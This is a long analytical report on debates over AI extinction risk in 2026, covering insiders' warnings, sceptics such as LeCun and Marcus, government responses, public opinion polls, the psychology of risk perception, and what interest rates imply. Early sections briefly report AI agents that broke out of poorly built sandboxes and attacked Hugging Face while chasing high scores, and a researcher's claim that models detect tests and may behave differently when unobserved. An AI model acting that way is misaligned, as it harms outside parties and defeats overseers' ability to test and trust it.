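Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's posts, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. The essay neither endorsed Hubinger's number nor disputed the danger. Amodei wanted companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

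Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same (reply quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In a second essay, Amodei added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

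Neither company stopped developing AI. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

### The sceptics

LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the summer's incidents on poor engineering and called them "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked of them, in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He called Amodei "completely deluded", and he thinks many people in AI safety have an agenda, which they got from the effective altruism movement, and that fear has clouded their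 judgement.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes, and an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about security at AI companies. His claim that the agents did what OpenAI had asked is harder to accept, because nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. If he means that OpenAI rewarded high scores and got agents that would do anything to achieve them, that is close to what worries the other side. The two sides disagree about whether better engineering will always be enough.

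Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected his conclusion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) finds no real evidence for a rumour that Coxon was a Democratic operative and calls it absurd to describe him as an entry-level employee. He accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, but sees little reason to think they know much about the world outside their field, including how wars work. Marcus does not think machines are trying to take over or soon will be, and says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence would kill every last person. RAND's study is a serious attempt at such an explanation, but it partly supports him because it found major obstacles on every route to extinction it examined.

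Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were still describing AI as a normal technology in May 2026. They dispute the probabilities given for extinction, which they think have no sound basis, more than the sincerity of the people who give them.

When thousands of people called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied that talk of powerful future minds distracts from harm that companies already do, such as exploiting workers and flooding the world with unreliable text. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that those who fear superintelligence and those who promise it both feed the same hype. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the two groups also share intellectual roots, some of them in eugenics. AI's results in mathematics have made it much harder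 to dismiss its abilities as hype. The harms Bender and Gebru point to are real and also deserve attention, but they are not evidence about how high the risk of extinction is.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics accuse AI companies of using warnings of extinction to convince investors that their products are powerful, and to win regulation that they can afford but smaller rivals cannot. Trent (2026) makes both accusations in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a personal blog, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and saying that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier.

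The charge fits company leaders fairly well. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If a chief executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence that the danger is real.

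But Amodei had co-written an influential paper on AI safety with Christiano in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the concern to sell its products. Karpf does not think he is pretending either. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Karpf notes that Amodei is very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators will achieve much, because the bank supervisors Amodei models them on are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. His argument is a good reason not to let the industry police itself, but it does not show that the risk is small.

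The critics also disagree about whether warnings of extinction work as marketing. Marcus thinks venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone says that AI will kill us all. LeCun calls such warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because they terrify the public. Both could be right, since the same warnings could attract investors and frighten the public.

The charge is much less plausible for people who resign. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. The charge also fits Hubinger's post poorly, because few companies would want the head of a safety team to announce, weeks before a planned listing, that the company has no plan for making its main product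 safe. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, though this is weaker evidence than Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested.

These cases show that much of the fear is sincere, although resigning also brings other rewards, such as attention. A sincere person can still be wrong. LeCun would not dispute that the fear is sincere, but he thinks it is paranoia.

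### Who joins an AI company and who speaks up

Sincere employees may still be a biased sample. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented the new company as more safety-minded, so it has attracted people who were already worried. Hubinger and Turner worked on preventing disaster, which few people would do unless they thought disaster was possible. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people grow more worried as they learn more, or only that the earliest employees joined because they were worried.

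Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. The people most afraid of AI may refuse to work on it, as Kestin and Soares suggest, and some who become afraid leave, as Coxon did. Employees with valuable shares also have a financial incentive to believe that their work is safe.

Researchers who fear extinction have more reason to post about it than colleagues who don't, so the nine warnings could come from a worried minority or a worried majority. If a company has 4,000 employees and 5% of them fear extinction, that is 200 people, far more than enough to fill an article with frightening quotations. The nine judgements are also not independent, because the researchers read the same arguments, know one another and in several cases were replying to the same post. The surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems because they invited people from the whole field. The typical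 estimate of the risk in those surveys was 5%.

### Governments

When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind. On 14 September he told a technology conference by telephone that the fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump wondered why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their own companies. His adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

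Other officials were dismissive. One at the Pentagon called the warning a doom loop, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Most of these responses concern the motives of those giving the warnings, or the consequences of falling behind China. Those consequences are a real reason to keep developing AI, but a country can need to win the race and still be endangered by what it builds. American politicians are also divided. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

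On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took nearly the opposite position to Trump. In a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British law.

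That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Essays in *Qiushi* are not law, but the Party chooses carefully what to publish there. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

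These positions suit each country's interests, since the country in the lead loses most from a slowdown and those behind gain most from rules that bind everyone. (*Qiushi*'s main readers are Party officials, however, so the essay probably wasn't aimed only at Washington.) Government statements are therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk. They are better evidence about how governments will respond, which was one of the four things that divided sceptics and worried forecasters.

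### What insiders can know

Some of the insiders' claims deserve more trust than others. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon, Marks and Wang are well placed to know what their colleagues believe, and even Marcus accepts what they say about that. Staff also see progress before the public does, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before supports their claims about the speed of progress.

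A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is a different kind of claim because, like the survey estimates, it depends largely on matters outside computer science. Working at an AI company gives people little insight into those matters. Christiano says his numbers express subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that could produce precise estimates. Familiarity with neural networks does not settle the question, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have it and still disagree.

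Insiders may also be losing some of their advantage over outsiders. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher with almost five years at OpenAI argues that models now recognise tests so well that experiments will soon reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control. If so, insiders cannot tell whether a model that behaves well in the laboratory is safe or has only detected the test, which is a reason to distrust both their reassurances and their alarm.

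Some of their predictions will be tested fairly soon. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government by November 2027. Amodei's fear about the internet covers March to September 2027. If neither event happens, that would not prove either of them wrong, since Christiano thought it more likely than not that no such system would arrive in time. A correct forecast would also do little to confirm anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy about the near future had almost no connection with how much risk they saw by 2100.

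## What the public believes and why belief seldom leads to action

In September 2026, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and most people said they were worried. But when The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters at the start of that summer, only 6% put AI among their top two political issues.

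Public opinion is poor evidence of how large the risk is. It does influence how governments respond.

### The polls of September 2026

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This included 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who called it "almost certain". Taken literally, "almost certain" is about as pessimistic as Roman Yampolskiy's view.

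CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. These answers are consistent with the 73%, because someone can fear both. Misuse could also lead to extinction, for example through an engineered pathogen, but the question covered harm of any kind.

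Americans don't much trust the people giving the warnings. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought these leaders sincerely believed that AI could kill humanity, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Concern has become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61% and 44%. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

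Democrats were more concerned than Republicans even before President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September. In a March YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In August, the opinion research firm Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Still, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

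People outside the United States are worried too. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of about 1,200 British adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned.

### How the wording changes the answer

| Poll | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov, US, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
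| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Politico, US, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% |

The highest figures come from the weakest statements, though wording does not explain all of the variation because the dates and countries also differ. AI "could potentially threaten" human survival even if the chance is tiny, and a threat does not always lead to extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could honestly say they are very concerned and also deny that extinction is likely.

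In March 2026, fewer people were worried that "a technology" would end the human race than had been worried that AI would in a poll of 20,810 adults three years earlier. These answers are inconsistent because AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI should also be worried about "a technology". AI researchers' answers about losing control of AI were inconsistent in the same way in 2023.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. The Quinnipiac poll offered four options. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it.

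In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people for the probability of human extinction from any cause. The median answer was 5% in two American samples of 185 and 251 people, and 15% among 143 people in China. The American median is close to the 6% that domain experts gave in the 2022 tournament. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would die out, only 3.1% of people named a time within the next hundred years. The results are compatible, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century should still name a later date as the most likely one.

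It is less clear how firmly people hold such numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed people the odds of other rare events before asking for an estimate, the answer was thousands of times lower. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% among participants given a short lesson in weighing risks and 12% among those who had no lesson.

### High concern, low priority

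In a poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI in their top two issues. So at least three quarters of those who thought extinction likely considered two other issues more important.

Other surveys show a similar pattern. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS 2026) asked Britons in June 2026 about important issues facing the country, they most often named the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). But the question is about issues facing Britain today, so someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2040 could reasonably leave AI out.

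YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. This is nearly the reverse of Ord's ranking, which puts AI and engineered pandemics far above nuclear war and climate change.

Coleman and colleagues found that the priority Americans give to preventing extinction depends on whether they have to weigh it against other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

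The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve first place. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above what most people thought the risk was. Most people were therefore consistent in not ranking it first, but these thresholds are very high for an event that would kill them and everyone they know.

People may also see little that they can do themselves. Of the Americans in the study, 92% thought humanity could take steps to reduce the risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8 and an ordinary citizen's at 3.0. Each person also benefits from a lower risk whether or not they helped reduce it, so even a frightened person has a reason to leave the work to others.

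Polls still show public support for regulating AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People give up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey, but the Engagious result suggests that governments don't need to persuade voters of the risk of extinction before regulating AI.

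A low-priority issue can also become a high priority quickly. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, one speaker compared AI to abortion. Polls already showed that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the ruling was overturned. Another speaker, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. For extinction risk, a smaller crisis would have to come first and leave enough time to respond.

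### An evening at Harvard

One explanation for the low priority is that most people have never heard the full argument. The Harvard event of March 2026 gives some idea of how they might respond to it. Newcomers there raised their estimates of the risk, while self-described experts did not. The event lasted about an hour, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered the survey both before and after.

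The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

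Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the audience, 93% agreed before the event and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, but in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The audience had chosen to come, so it was probably not typical even of Harvard.

Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number right after hearing him, even anonymously. Nobody asked them again weeks later, or checked whether they had written to a politician or given money, so the study doesn't show whether people who become more worried then act on it.

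### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit disagreed, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time, and extinction would prevent that.

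Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and lowered the 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. They then varied the question:

- One group read the basic version.
- A second read about zebras dying instead of people.
- A third read about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them.
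- A fourth read the basic version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences.
- A fifth learned that any survivors would eventually recover and enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater. It leaves out the minority who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
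|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit predicted, most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. They seem to think first of the victims, and most of the possible victims are already among the 80%. More people notice what the loss of a whole species means when the scenario involves no deaths or when the victims are zebras. A single reminder about the future doubled the share who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction is the greater loss.

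Most of these effects appeared again in the American sample of 855 people, but the difference between the sterility and basic versions could be chance. Oxford students responded similarly, with 37% agreeing with Parfit on the basic version and 77% on the wonderful-future version. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% agreed with him even on the basic version, though only 28 of them answered it.

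The majority's answer is not simply a mistake. The last version not only draws attention to the future but also describes it as wonderful. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans what they expected if humanity survived, the average answer was a world only slightly better than today's. Those who expected a better world also thought extinction would be worse. People can also disagree on the ethical question of how much future generations should count.

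The experiment explains why people might treat extinction as little worse than other enormous disasters, but not why they aren't more alarmed by a disaster that would kill everyone now alive. A 5% chance of that should frighten even someone who cares nothing for future generations.

### Large numbers

One possible reason is scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people told that 2,000 birds would die offered $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

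Critics pointed out that the survey also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so all three may have sounded minor. In many later studies, people offered more to prevent a larger harm, but their offers usually rose far less than in proportion. It is therefore well established that people respond weakly to numbers, but not that they ignore them completely, as in the bird study.

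Coleman and colleagues tried to correct for this. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. Among the half who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, the median was 9.5%. Thinking about the city first therefore led people to give more weight to the larger number of deaths. But the world has about 8,300 times as many people as that city, so if people cared in proportion to expected deaths, the probability they required would be 8,300 times lower for the world than for the city.

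The people who lowered their requirement gave extinction no higher priority than other participants did when comparing it with healthcare, education and three other issues. The 10-to-15-minute lesson in weighing risks by expected value (multiplying how likely an event is by how bad it would be) did not change people's priorities either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed.

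Their data give some reason to doubt it. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over the other issues, participants who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The two samples came from the same recruitment website two months apart. Perhaps the first group cared more because they had just read about a risk that would kill everyone. If so, reading about such a risk can change people's priorities, even though the arithmetic does not.

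### Remembered disasters and calm neighbours

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973, and later experiments have supported the general idea well. People have no example of human extinction to remember, so this habit should make it seem unlikely to them.

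That fits the high ranking of nuclear war, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. It fits pandemics less well, because only about a quarter of Americans chose a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction, even though COVID-19 had recently killed millions of people. The rest may have concluded from COVID-19 that humanity survives pandemics.

Memory and vivid examples can inflate fear too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. Films about murderous robots might similarly make an AI takeover seem more likely. Some of the concern in the September polls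 may have come from a month of frightening news. However, 53% in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

People also take their cue from those around them. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley left students filling in forms while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Later studies confirm that bystanders make people less likely to act, but the effect is weaker when the danger is obvious. In recordings of street fights, at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten.

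Yudkowsky has used the smoke experiment to explain why people who privately worry about AI may stay quiet, but this is conjecture. The students had minutes to decide whether the smoke in front of them meant something was wrong, while people have had years to think about AI and can read public warnings from its makers. The idea would be easier to believe if experiments showed that people lower their estimates of extinction risk after meeting calm experts.

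Trippenbach and colleagues offer three more explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The explanation about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. A group of laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments and did not find the effect. The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a robust finding, but its link to concern about AI is a guess.

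The team's own results are more useful than these explanations. Several of its members work for organisations that want the public to demand stricter rules for AI, so they had good reason to find out which messages work. When they tested several themes on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

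All of these explanations rest on the assumption that people ought to be more worried than they are. A simpler possibility is that many people have heard the warnings and don't believe them, or believe them only slightly. A sceptic could use the same list of biases to explain why so many people are worried, so the existence of a bias is not enough to show which side is wrong about the risk.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

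Some critics think extinction already gets too much attention. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and disputes. These critics worry that fear of superintelligence draws limited attention away from biased software, false information and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

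The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

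This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about anything else. The March 2026 YouGov poll, taken after three years of public warnings, is consistent with it. In that poll, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, roughly twice the share who feared that it would end the human race.

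However, the experiments measured opinions within minutes of people reading a few headlines. Many critics worry more about what politicians, journalists and funders do over months or years. A parliamentary committee that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition, even if every member still cares about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study that kind of competition. Testing it would mean tracking the agendas and budgets of parliaments, newsrooms and funders as warnings about extinction become more or less common.

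## What markets imply and how much a small chance of extinction matters

Someone who expects everyone to be dead in ten years has little reason to save for retirement. If enough investors thought that way, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Long-term interest rates might therefore show how seriously investors take the risk of extinction, even if they answer surveys differently.

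### Fear of extinction and the price of borrowing

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base this argument on a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. People discount the future at the rate ρ, partly from impatience and partly because they may not live to see it. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

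A chance of extinction raises ρ. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. That person should be happy to borrow at any rate below 100%, because there is an even chance that nobody will be left to collect the debt. For small risks, each percentage point of annual risk adds about one point to the interest rate. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, so if investors generally believed the risk was that high, ten-year real rates should be about 2.2 points higher than otherwise.

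The American ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Subtracting the 2.2 points that widespread belief in a 20% risk would add leaves 0.7%, which is low but not unheard of. So interest rates do not strictly rule out such a belief, though it would leave little room for anything else that keeps rates up.

The change over time is more informative. The ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and has since risen by 1.3 points. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would now put the risk over the next ten years about 12 percentage points higher than they did then. Thirty-year rates have risen by a similar amount, reaching 3.02% on 20 August (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found that the increase in nominal ten-year rates between February and September was mostly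 in real rates, so higher expected inflation does not explain most of it.

But the rise in interest rates since the pandemic has more ordinary explanations. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview from March, Halperin attributes it mainly to central banks' fight against inflation. He thinks technology companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up too. He called the thirty-year rate, then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations of AI held by people in San Francisco.

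Those expectations include enormous growth as well as extinction. Both raise interest rates, because people who expect to be rich also have less reason to save. With typical values for ρ and σ, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. In a model that Chow and colleagues built around one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, the thirty-year rate is 5.8% if the AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. High rates would therefore not show which outcome investors expected, but fairly low rates are evidence that they expect neither very soon.

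Interest rates are much less useful for detecting smaller risks. A 10% risk within ten years, which Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable", would add about one percentage point to rates, less than the rise since 2022. The median domain expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 6% by 2100. If spread evenly, that risk would add less than a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves the bond market.

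### Why the price might be wrong

An investor who correctly predicts extinction cannot collect after it happens, so betting that interest rates will rise pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI killed everyone overnight, the market might never correct itself. They point out that someone who expects extinction could instead borrow now and spend the money, which makes sense even if nobody else ever agrees. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and a few thousand worried researchers borrowing to spend more would not move the market for American government debt.

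Some evidence suggests that people who expect to die sooner save less. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. However, these people faced a well-understood personal danger, and people may react differently to a disputed forecast of human extinction.

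Expecting a catastrophe that left survivors could lower interest rates rather than raise them, because people who fear a war or a depression often save more to have something to live on afterwards. An investor who expected a nuclear war to kill billions but not everyone might therefore buy safe bonds.

AI could also lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve officials have been debating how AI will affect interest rates.

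Investors may also never have thought seriously about extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how American bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

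This suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI, but their reaction was the opposite of what growing fear of extinction would predict. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would have removed almost 3 points of annual risk, which is probably more than investors saw in the first place. Another possible explanation is that AI's gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and save more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by about a tenth of a point around the typical release of a model that anyone can download. With those releases included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

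Bond prices are therefore moderate evidence that the average investor does not expect extinction within a decade. They show very little about whether the risk is 1%, 0.1% or zero.

### What a small risk is worth to people alive now

In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 0.1% risk of extinction amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, more than the 7 million officially attributed to COVID-19. A 1% risk amounts to 83 million.

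*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts a dollar value on such risks. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. The figure describes what people will pay to avoid small dangers, as if a thousand people each paid $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that amount is 5 or 6% of GDP a year. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

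This is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth, but spending might remove only a little of it. In the main example, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that at most half of it is avoidable, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years.

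That spending looks far too high. It would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of spending as if it were one. Even so, its recommended spending is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, because the first dollars would not reduce the risk enough to justify spending them.

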